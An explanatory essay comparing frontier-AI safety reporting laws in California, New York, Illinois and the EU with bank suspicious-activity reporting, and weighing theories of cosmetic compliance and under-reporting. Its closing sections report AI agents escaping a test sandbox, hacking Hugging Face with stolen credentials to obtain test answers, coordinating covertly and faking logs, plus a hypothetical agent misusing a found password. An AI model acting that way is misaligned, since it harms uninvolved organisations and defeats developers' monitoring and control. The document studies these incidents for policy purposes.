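# Could AI safety rules turn into defensive box-checking? The comparison with anti-money-laundering compliance

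## How suspicious-activity reporting and AI safety rules work

Anti-money-laundering law requires banks to monitor their customers' transactions and report to the government any that may involve the proceeds of crime. In the United States, this duty comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its later amendments. The main tool is the suspicious activity report (SAR), which a bank must file when it suspects that a transaction is linked to a crime. Banks and other financial firms now file almost five million of these reports a year. Critics say that many of them protect the bank from blame but give the police little information.

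Since 2024, the European Union and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring companies that build the most capable AI systems to document how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents. Like the bank reporting rules, these laws make private companies write down risks that they can see more easily than the state can. The two systems differ more than the comparison first suggests, and how they work partly determines whether AI safety paperwork could become defensive box-checking, as critics say bank reporting has.

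### From a bank alert to an investigator

A hypothetical landscaping firm deposits $9,500 in cash on a Monday, $9,400 on Wednesday and $9,600 on Friday, each at a different branch, and then wires $28,000 abroad. The bank's monitoring software compares every transaction with a set of rules and statistical patterns. One common rule flags repeated cash deposits just under $10,000, so the Friday deposit triggers an alert.

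The alert only prompts a person to look. An analyst opens the customer's file, compares the deposits with the turnover the firm declared when it opened the account, and checks for earlier alerts. If the analyst finds an ordinary explanation, such as landscaping customers paying in cash during a busy spring, they write it down and close the alert. Otherwise the case goes to a more senior investigator in the bank's compliance department, and then to whoever has authority to file a report.

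A bank must file a suspicious-activity report when a transaction of $5,000 or more passes through it and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer arranged the transaction to evade the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. This legal test is low, since the bank needs no proof. The bank has 30 days to file after it detects the relevant facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. The form has fields for names, accounts, dates, amounts and the type of activity, followed by a narrative in which the bank explains what happened and why it looked wrong.

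A bank that files a suspicious-activity report may not tell the customer, who could then move the money or destroy records. The ban covers any information that would reveal the report's existence, and it also binds the bank's directors and employees. Federal law also protects the bank from civil suits over the report.

The SAR goes electronically to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, which keeps it in a database with the other reports required by the Bank Secrecy Act. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), 464 law enforcement, regulatory and national security agencies can search that database through the bureau's own tool. An agent already looking into the landscaping firm may find the report by searching for the firm's name. A SAR Review Team may also pick it out unprompted. In these teams, officers from several agencies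 meet regularly to read filings and assign leads. The IRS, the US tax agency, leads or joins such teams in 94 federal judicial districts. How often anyone opens a given report is disputed.

If the firm had deposited all $28,500 on one day, the bank would have had to file a second kind of document, the currency transaction report. Banks must file one for cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, even if nobody suspects anything. Several smaller transactions count together if they fall on the same business day, even at different branches or in different accounts, as Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* explains. Deliberately splitting deposits to stay under the limit is itself a crime, known as structuring, which is why the software flags the landscaper's pattern. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. According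 to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, an adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023.

Financial institutions filed 4.7 million SARs and 20.5 million currency reports in fiscal year 2024, and 4.8 million and 21.5 million in fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025) puts the 2024 daily average at 12,870 SARs and 56,160 currency reports. Banks and other deposit-taking institutions filed 2.6 million of the 2024 SARs, and other businesses with the same duty, such as money transmitters, casinos and securities brokers, filed the rest. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025) attributes about 45 percent of all SARs to ten institutions, an average of more than 200,000 each.

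FinCEN has overall authority to punish breaches of the Bank Secrecy Act, including failing to file a required report. Federal banking supervisors also examine banks' monitoring systems and case files and can impose their own penalties. The Department of Justice can prosecute wilful failures. In fiscal 2025 FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties on TD Bank, the cash carrier Brink's and a California casino. Institutions face no comparable penalty for reporting an innocent customer.

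### The documents AI companies write

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. It usually covers a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons or large-scale hacking, and sets a capability threshold for each, which is the level of skill at which the company commits to stronger safeguards or to withholding the model. The closest equivalent at a bank is the written compliance programme, which specifies which transactions staff should monitor and when to escalate them.

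An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers might measure hacking skill by giving the model access to a practice network and a fixed number of attempts, then counting the machines it breaks into. They might study behavior by giving it a simulated office job in which cheating would be easy. A full write-up records the task, the model's tools, the number of attempts and the scoring method, then compares the result with the framework's threshold.

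The company publishes the results alongside the AI model in a model card (or system card), which describes the model's tests, limits and safeguards. Banking has no close counterpart, since a bank shares its monitoring results only with its supervisors. An AI company can also commission an external audit, in which an outside body checks its safety claims.

In an incident report, an AI company tells a public authority what went wrong, when, and why the event counts as reportable. Like a SAR, the report follows a specific event. But a bank files a SAR about its customer, whereas an AI company reports a failure of its own product or security to an authority that may be able to fine it. The incentives to report too much or too little are therefore unlikely to be equally strong in the two industries.

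### What SB 53 requires

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law is partly meant to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an approach in which companies are trusted to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies have the power to verify their claims.

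The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply to large developers.

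A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework". The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten matters, among them:

- how it sets and tests the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and what safeguards follow;
- how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house;
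- how it uses outside parties to assess risks;
- how it secures the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts;
- how it handles risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The statute specifies the topics the framework must cover but lets the company decide the content. It does not require specific tests or set a pass mark. However, once the company has published its framework, failing to comply with it violates state law.

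Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. The basic report need only give a website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. A model card that contains this information satisfies the requirement. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule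 they specify. A separate clause forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

"Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaping the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

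On that definition rests another, the "critical safety incident", which is the event a developer must report. Four things qualify:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, where this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test built to provoke such behaviour.

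Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments limited certain categories to events that result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. On the state's form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from January 2027 the Office must publish anonymised, aggregated information about them each year. Unlike a bank that files a suspicious-activity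 report (SAR), the developer is free to tell the public about what it reported.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. That is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't. SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they disclose a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities.

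### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act reuse most of California's definitions, including the four critical safety incidents. The laws differ in their deadlines and penalties, and Illinois adds an auditor.

Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, dates the final version to March 27, 2026. Under New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the amended text, the 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. This is closer to the "reason to suspect" standard in bank reporting than California's rule is, which counts from discovery. New York also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each matter, while SB 53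 does not include those words. The reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state agency that supervises banks and insurers.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a similar 72-hour rule and adds a yearly external audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on the quality of the developer's internal controls and on whether it has substantially complied with its duties to publish and follow a framework. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later.

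The EU's AI Act covers smaller developers than California's law does. All providers of general-purpose AI models must keep documentation for authorities and downstream companies, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, falls into this class. The Act's *Article 55* requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure, and track and report serious incidents. On timing, *Recital 115* specifies only that they should track and report incidents without undue delay.

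The specific deadlines come from the Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily sign to show that they comply. Its chapter on severe risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also covers risk assessment and safety frameworks. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the deadlines range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The Code requires much more information than California's four items. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, a signatory must describe the chain of events, the harm, the model's part in it, the root cause and the corrective action. It must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

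| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 | Starts January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 | In force; enforcement of general-purpose model rules since August 2, 2026 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of models with systemic risk |
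| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days by severity, under the Code |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate rule of this kind |
| Yearly external audit | No | No | Yes | No, but the AI Office can demand access to test a model |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

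The possible fines differ widely. Under the European formula, a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. But the Commission describes technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where those discussions are not enough.

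### Three failures under one word

People who worry that such rules will turn into "box-checking" may mean different failures: defensive filing, cosmetic compliance or under-reporting. It helps to distinguish them because a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, a higher threshold for reports would discourage defensive filing but could let real dangers go unreported.

Defensive filing means reporting to avoid blame or a fine, regardless of how suspicious the activity seems. For example, a retired teacher sells a vintage car, and the buyer's $15,000 transfer sets off an alert. The bank's analyst sees the bill of sale and believes it, but files a SAR anyway because an examiner might later question a closed alert, and nobody will question a filed one. At an AI company, the legal department might send New York's new office a report whenever a model does something odd in a routine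 test, even though no one there thinks the event meets the legal definition. Each such report is a false positive, a report on something harmless. Enough false positives produce the crying wolf effect, in which reports become so common that they no longer help identify the cases that matter.

Cosmetic compliance means having policies and procedures that satisfy a regulator or court without changing the conduct they are meant to govern. The paperwork may still be complete, on time and accurate. A bank might have a thick manual, yearly staff training and modern monitoring software, but set the software's sensitivity so that it never produces more alerts than the existing staff can clear. An AI company might publish a framework that covers all ten of California's topics and run every evaluation it lists, but convene its safety committee only after the sales team has announced the release date.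 The company then releases the model on the same day, with the same safeguards, as it would have without the framework.

Under-reporting produces false negatives, which are missing reports on harmful events that the authorities need to know about. Sometimes a company breaks the rules, as when a branch manager tells staff not to report a profitable customer's cash deposits. In other cases the rules do not cover the event. Suppose an AI agent finds a password during an ordinary coding task, uses it to enter a supplier's computers and copies thousands of customer records. Engineers notice the same evening and shut the agent down. Nobody is hurt, the agent did not deceive its developer, and the damage is far below $1 billion. Under SB 53, the company would not have to report the incident to the state.

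## The view that AI safety rules will become box-checking

Scholars who expect written safety duties to become a ritual worry mainly about cosmetic compliance. Economists usually attribute a bank's excess reports to the fines for failing to file one, but cosmetic compliance can arise without such fines, wherever an authority can see a company's procedures but not whether they work. Lawyers, sociologists and an accounting professor developed this theory from the 1990s on, in work on corporate crime, workplace safety and job discrimination. How far it applies to AI depends on how closely AI companies and their regulators resemble those in the earlier cases.

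### How companies shape the rules that bind them

Since 1991, US judges have sentenced companies convicted of federal crimes under the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines. The judge works out a base fine, then multiplies it by a figure between 0.05 and 4 that reflects how blameworthy the company was. An "effective" programme to prevent and detect crime can lower the fine by up to 60 percent. Such a programme usually consists of a written code of conduct, staff training, monitoring, a channel for reporting violations and a senior manager in charge. Environmental and health care regulators later borrowed the idea.

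Kimberly Krawiec argues in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that this arrangement encourages companies to copy the visible parts of a good compliance programme. A judge who examines such a programme years later has little means of telling it from a good one. She divides the process into four phases, which she warns overlap in practice.

In the first, a legislature passes an incomplete law. Krawiec takes this idea from the economics of contracts. Drafters cannot foresee every situation, and some of what matters, such as how hard someone is trying, may be obvious to the parties but impossible to prove in court. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, for example, bans job discrimination without defining it or explaining how an employer could show that it does not discriminate.

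In the second phase, lawyers, consultants and personnel managers tell executives what the law demands. These advisers gain work and standing if the legal risk looks large and they can supply the remedy. Executives want to disturb the business as little as possible, so a code of conduct and a training day suit both groups. The advisers may be sincere, since people readily persuade themselves that advice which benefits them also benefits the client. Krawiec's example is wrongful dismissal. Personnel journals in the 1980s warned of an "explosion" of lawsuits, while a RAND study put the annual cost of jury trials at $2.56 per worker.

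In the third phase, one reading of the law spreads through conferences, newsletters and client memos until it becomes the industry standard. In the fourth, a court or agency has to decide whether a company did enough. Because the court or agency is short of time and expertise, it compares the company with its peers. Once it approves the standard package, companies without it look negligent, and more of them buy it.

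Internal grievance procedures went through all four phases. From the 1960s on, writers in personnel and legal journals promised employers that such procedures would keep discrimination complaints out of court and impress the judge if a case got there. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and law professor at Berkeley, tested these promises with Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger in a study that Krawiec relies on. The procedures had almost no effect on the number of outside complaints. Before 1986, employers had raised them as a defence in only 13 cases, and only six of the courts showed any willingness to consider it. Employers adopted the procedures anyway. In 1986, the Supreme Court suggested that a better-designed procedure might have helped a bank accused of harassment. In 116 later cases that raised the defence, 91 percent of the courts indicated that a well-structured procedure could protect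 an employer, and in 36 percent of the cases it did. In 1998 the Court turned the idea, which had been wrong when consultants first sold it, into a formal defence.

### The studies behind the argument

This history explains how a useless programme could win legal approval, but it does not show that the programmes are useless. Krawiec looked for empirical research on whether they are, and found little.

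Krawiec's most detailed source on ethics codes is Mark Schwartz (2001), who interviewed 57 employees at four large Canadian companies for about an hour each. They overwhelmingly said that the code had not altered their behavior, and could not give specific instances where it had. Schwartz concluded that codes change conduct only "on very rare occasions". Such interviews depend on people noticing and admitting why they acted as they did. Krawiec also cites studies that find an effect, but many share this weakness or rely on hypothetical dilemmas.

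She could identify only three large studies of the fuller programmes that the sentencing guidelines recommend, and none found that these programmes deter crime. M. Cash Mathews (1987) counted the actions that four federal agencies took against 485 corporations between 1973 and 1980 and found little relationship between violations and codes of conduct, even codes with enforcement mechanisms. Marie McKendall, Beverly DeMarr and Catherine Jones-Rikkers (2002) compared companies' programmes with their workplace-safety violations over time. The programmes made no difference to the overall record, but companies with more of the recommended elements had more wilful and repeat violations, the kind in which managers are most likely to be involved. McKendall and her colleagues speculated that some companies use a programme to hide management's part or to reduce the penalty. It is also possible that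 a bad record leads a company to adopt a programme.

The evidence on diversity training was similar. Katerina Bezrukova and Karen Jehn reviewed 20 studies and found that training often made participants more aware of diversity issues, but they saw little sign that it changed attitudes or behavior. They thought it was too soon for firm conclusions. Krawiec therefore concluded that courts and legislatures were granting large legal benefits to programs that nobody had shown to work.

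### Compliance as insurance

A company may have good reason to pay for a compliance programme even if it does not prevent crime. Laufer (1999), in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance*, compared the purchase to insurance. Insured people tend to take less care, as when a driver with full cover parks on a rough street. Economists call this moral hazard. In Laufer's account, a corporation buys just enough compliance to move liability away from itself. It then has less reason to be careful, because any crime looks like the act of a "wayward" employee who ignored the training.

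Prosecutors have reason to accept the exchange because the company's lawyers help them build a case against the employee. In return, the company gets a civil settlement or leniency. This may explain why only two organizations received the sentencing discount for an effective programme between 1994 and 2001, a fact that otherwise counts against Krawiec's argument. She says large companies seldom reach sentencing because they negotiate a settlement or plea in which the programme plays an important part. Laufer likewise reports that small private businesses account for more than 95 percent of corporate convictions, though there are also far more small businesses than large ones.

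### Judges who take the structure as proof

Edelman gave the most developed account of the fourth phase. In her theory of legal endogeneity, the meaning of a law comes partly from the organizations it is supposed to govern. They respond to a vague law by creating offices and policies that signal respect for it. These structures spread until they seem normal, and judges, many of whom have run or represented organizations, start to treat them as evidence that an organization obeys the law. In *When organizations rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested the theory on federal court opinions in discrimination cases and found that judges deferred more to such structures over time.

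In *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) then examined who wins when judges defer. They sampled every fiftieth qualifying case from a legal database, for a total of 1,024 opinions from 1965 to 1999. Law students with at least 100 hours of training coded how the judge treated 45 kinds of structure, such as grievance procedures, evaluation systems and anti-harassment policies. They recorded deference when a judge used a structure as a sign of non-discrimination without asking whether it was adequate, while calling it adequate despite strong evidence in the opinion that it was not, or while admitting its defects.

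*Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000) is an example of the last kind. The employer's policy required a woman to report harassment first to her immediate supervisor, who was the man she accused, and gave no guarantee against retaliation. The court acknowledged the problem and still ruled for the employer, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do".

Employers were much more likely to win outright when the judge deferred, even after the researchers controlled for the judge's politics, the type of claim, the year and the plaintiff's resources. The effect was larger among liberal judges, so sympathy for business is a less likely explanation. But a statistical analysis of written opinions cannot fully rule out that some judges decided for the employer first and then cited the policy as a convenient reason. On average, judges examined about half of the structures that they either examined or deferred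 to.

### Audits of the control system

Sending in an auditor, an obvious remedy, can reproduce the problem in the audit itself. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, explained why in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can rarely repeat the work under review, so they check the system that is meant to control it. At a bank, they may confirm that analysts closed every alert on time, recorded a reason and obtained a signature, without checking whether the landscaper with the cash deposits was laundering money. The bank then has an incentive to build controls that produce tidy records, because those are the controls an auditor can approve.

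The distortion also affects which risks firms examine. *Reforming auditing and risk management to improve governance*, a case study from the UK's national assessment of university research (REF), summarizes Power's analysis of the financial crisis. According to that analysis, risks that were easy to audit received more attention than difficult and complex ones. Each firm checked itself as a separate entity, so the dangers in the connections between firms went largely unexamined.

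### Why AI might follow the same course

AI regulators would find it even harder than a discrimination court to judge a programme by its results. Employers make thousands of hiring decisions that a researcher can count, but the catastrophes that SB 53 addresses are too rare for that. If one company's safeguards hold the chance of a catastrophe to 1 in 1,000 a year, and another's sham safeguards leave it at 1 in 100, the first has a 99 percent chance of going ten years without one and the second has a 90 percent chance. A regulator could therefore learn almost nothing from a clean record about whether a company's safeguards work. It has to rely on tests and documents, which come mostly from the companies.

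California's law rewards vagueness because it holds developers to frameworks whose content they choose themselves. A company that promises a particular hacking test before every release risks a fine if it skips one, whereas a promise to "consider appropriate testing" is hard to break. Competitors, customers and staff may push companies to be more specific, and New York's demand for detail leaves less room for evasion. But officials have no minimum standard they can cite to call a framework inadequate. Researchers have begun to score the published frameworks, though a company could score well for its text and still comply only superficially.

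Edelman's theory closely fits the origin of these documents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were publishing safety frameworks before any US state required one, and California then made a framework of this general kind compulsory, so the companies had supplied the form of compliance before the law existed. This is a reason for suspicion, but it does not prove a defect, since legislators may also copy a practice because it is good.

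Illinois's yearly audit is open to Power's objection, because it covers the developer's internal controls and whether the developer follows its own framework. A company could pass on both counts even if its framework set its danger thresholds far too high.

Laufer's insurance argument applies less well to AI safety rules. SB 53 does not reduce other penalties for a company that has a framework, so a framework gives less protection than a compliance programme does in a criminal case. Europe is closer to the American model for compliance programmes, because a company can sign the Code of Practice to show that it complies with the AI Act. In any country, a company sued after a disaster could also cite its framework as evidence of reasonable care, and the court would then face the same question as the judges in the discrimination cases.

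### Safety techniques as legal influence

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, extend the suspicion to the period when legislators are still deciding what to require. They draw on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 described how programmers designed file-sharing networks to get around copyright law. Wu distinguished mechanisms of avoidance, which make an existing law easier to escape, from mechanisms of change, which win a more favourable law and which he thought of as mainly lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that safety techniques can also win a more favourable law.

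Their examples of avoidance come from privacy technology. In federated learning, users' devices do part of the training and send back only the results, so the developer never holds the raw data. This can protect users, but it can also prevent an inspector from examining the data. In 2021 Google told the European Commission that techniques of this kind would make it difficult to show compliance with the draft AI Act's rules on datasets.

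Yew and Judge's main example of change is evaluations, and they point to a tension in how AI companies describe them. In their own frameworks, the companies treat the tests as rigorous enough to trigger safeguards, but in policy debates they call the science "nascent". Anthropic gave this as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early" in its 2024 comments on SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. OpenAI used the same word in 2023 when it urged governments to help the science mature. Companies also help fund the academics and institutes that do this research, which makes the voluntary system look more independent than it is.

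Both descriptions can be true, because a test may be good enough to guide a company's decision but too unsettled to write into a statute. Yew and Judge say they do not consider the techniques necessarily ineffective. Their evidence, largely companies' public statements, shows that safety work can serve a company's legal interests, but it does not show how much any law changed as a result. They come closest with open-source software. Google sought an exemption for it from the AI Act in 2021, and the final text included a partial one. Their concern about voluntary commitments has lost some force now that breaking a published framework is illegal in California, but their concern that companies supply the content still applies.

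### Opposite remedies from one diagnosis

Krawiec named two harms of cosmetic programmes, which suggest different remedies. Companies that misbehave escape punishment, and companies that behave well spend money on structures they do not need. Someone troubled mostly by the first will want the state to stop accepting paperwork. For AI, this could mean that the government sets a legal limit on what a company may release, or that a company is liable for harm however good its documents were. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025), whom Yew and Judge cite, warn that demands for more evidence can serve to delay regulation, as they did with tobacco and climate change.

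Someone worried mostly about box-checking will want fewer duties. If nobody yet knows which tests predict a catastrophe, a law that requires frameworks and summaries takes up safety staff's time and may falsely reassure the public. The burden would be heaviest for small companies, which is one argument for California's high revenue threshold.

The diagnosis alone does not settle which remedy is better. A binding capability limit would depend on the same immature tests, because the government would have to measure capability to enforce it. Liability for harm avoids that problem, because a court needs to establish only the harm and its cause. But liability works poorly for the largest disasters, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

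### How well the evidence holds up

The main reply to the pessimists is that their evidence is mixed, as Krawiec herself said, and that much of it dates from before 2003. It also tends to understate success, because researchers usually count recorded violations or complaints, and a working programme may bring more of them to light. In Edelman's study, complaints inside the organization rose where employers had introduced grievance procedures. Krawiec accepts that this probably reflects employees feeling freer to speak up rather than more discrimination. The procedures had therefore changed what people did, even though companies adopted them partly for show.

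Later research has also identified which programmes work. Krieger and colleagues report that Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) found that the number of women and minority managers rose where employers had concrete goals and were held accountable for meeting them. One example was an agreement with the federal office that oversees government contractors, which set targets and a timetable for hiring and promotion. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little, and some may have done harm. Researchers in Edelman's field have not settled when a symbolic structure becomes effective. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a discussion of her book on the subject, lists this as a question for future research.

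These findings weaken the prediction that written duties must become empty ritual. They also support part of the theory, because the structures that failed were mostly those for which nobody had to show a result. Some parts of AI safety can have measurable goals. An outsider with access could check whether a company ran its tests before release, or how many days it took to fix a known hole in the security around its model weights. It is much harder to measure whether the company set its danger threshold at the right level, and the pessimists' argument is strongest on that question.

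## The view that AI companies will report too little, not too much

Some legislators, lawyers and AI researchers think that AI companies, unlike banks, will report too little rather than too much. In their view, the companies have so little reason to report, and such narrow duties to do so, that the authorities will miss dangers. Part of their reasoning is that outsiders can argue that a published safety framework sets its danger threshold too high, but they can't challenge an incident report that a company never wrote.

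### Why the incentives differ from a bank's

A bank that files an unnecessary SAR loses little more than some of an analyst's time, but an AI company that reports a critical safety incident is describing its own failure. The report may show that the company broke its own safety framework, for which California's attorney general can sue, and customers and investors may learn of the incident.

Some invented figures illustrate the difference. Suppose an AI company's lawyers expect that reporting a borderline event would cost $5 million, mostly in lost contracts and lawsuits if the news gets out. If the company doesn't report, they see a one-in-four chance that the state will learn of the event and prove that it was reportable. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the expected fine is only $250,000, so the company stays silent. A bank might spend $500 on a suspicious activity report (SAR) to avoid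 a one-in-10,000 chance of a $100 million penalty. The expected penalty is $10,000, so the bank files.

The real gap may be smaller. California keeps incident reports out of public records, so filing one harms a company less than a public announcement would. But the state may share the report with the legislature, the governor or federal agencies, so the company can't be sure who will see it.

The number of companies matters too. SB 53's main duties fall on a handful of developers, whereas many thousands of businesses, including banks, must file SARs. If ten AI companies each reported an incident every week, California would receive 520 reports a year, while FinCEN receives almost 13,000 SARs on an average day.

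### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI internally tested how well its models could hack, after switching off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route outward was an internal service that fetched software from public repositories. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then reasoned that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the test answers, and broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials.

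About 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face over six days in July, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. These figures come from an investigation by the research nonprofit METR, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents also faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

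Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it, and announced it on July 16 without naming OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models were responsible. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 logs of its own tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, described them at a legislative hearing on August 10 (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). An outside evaluator had left the test environment connected to the internet, although Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no access. The real organisations' names closely resembled those of the fictional targets. Meta also disclosed unauthorised access by its systems.

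### The incidents set against the law

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing that the OpenAI incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Each of the law's four categories combines several elements, and the Hugging Face attack satisfied some of those elements.

| Category | What SB 53 requires | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
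| Access to weights | Someone accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's weights without permission | No sign of this |
| | Death or bodily injury results | None known |
| Catastrophic harm | The model carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control | Yes |
| | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Nothing close to this |
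| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a frontier model | Arguably yes |
| | Death or bodily injury results | None known |
| Deception | The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Probably, given the faked logs |
| | This happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour | Open to argument |
| | The behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

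The first three categories don't apply because nobody died or was hurt and the damage was too small. The deception category is harder to rule out. The statute excludes only a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. A model that falsifies its logs during a hacking test is doing something the testers didn't ask for, so the exclusion may not apply, although KQED described the law as excluding this kind of evaluation.

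The remaining question is whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. John Lindsay of OpenAI testified that three unusual conditions had combined: the improvised message channel, an unusually persistent internal model, and hacking tests run with reduced safeguards. On his account, the episode is weak evidence about models in ordinary use. A critic could point out that the agents coordinated an attack on an uninvolved company and concealed part of what they did. Snow did not explain which element he thought was missing, and he spoke before METR published its findings.

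When asked about loss of control at the same hearing, Lindsay said he could not yet give a "categorical legal or policy classification". OpenAI had announced its role 20 days earlier, and SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. A company could argue that it discovers such an incident only when its lawyers classify the event as one. New York's reporting period starts when the developer has reason to believe that an incident has occurred, which leaves less room for that argument.

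Anthropic's cases are easier to classify. Guru said Claude had not broken out of a sandbox, and nothing she described involved deceiving Anthropic. At least one of the models was not a frontier model, so the duty to report would not have covered what it did.

### What the companies disclosed anyway

OpenAI eventually published far more than SB 53 would have required. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 37-page post-mortem by OpenAI and a 91-page analysis by the independent groups METR and Redwood Research. California's form has only four short items. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that the voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under the law.

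But OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. According to Mission Local, the investigators could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem, both of which a regulator would want to know.

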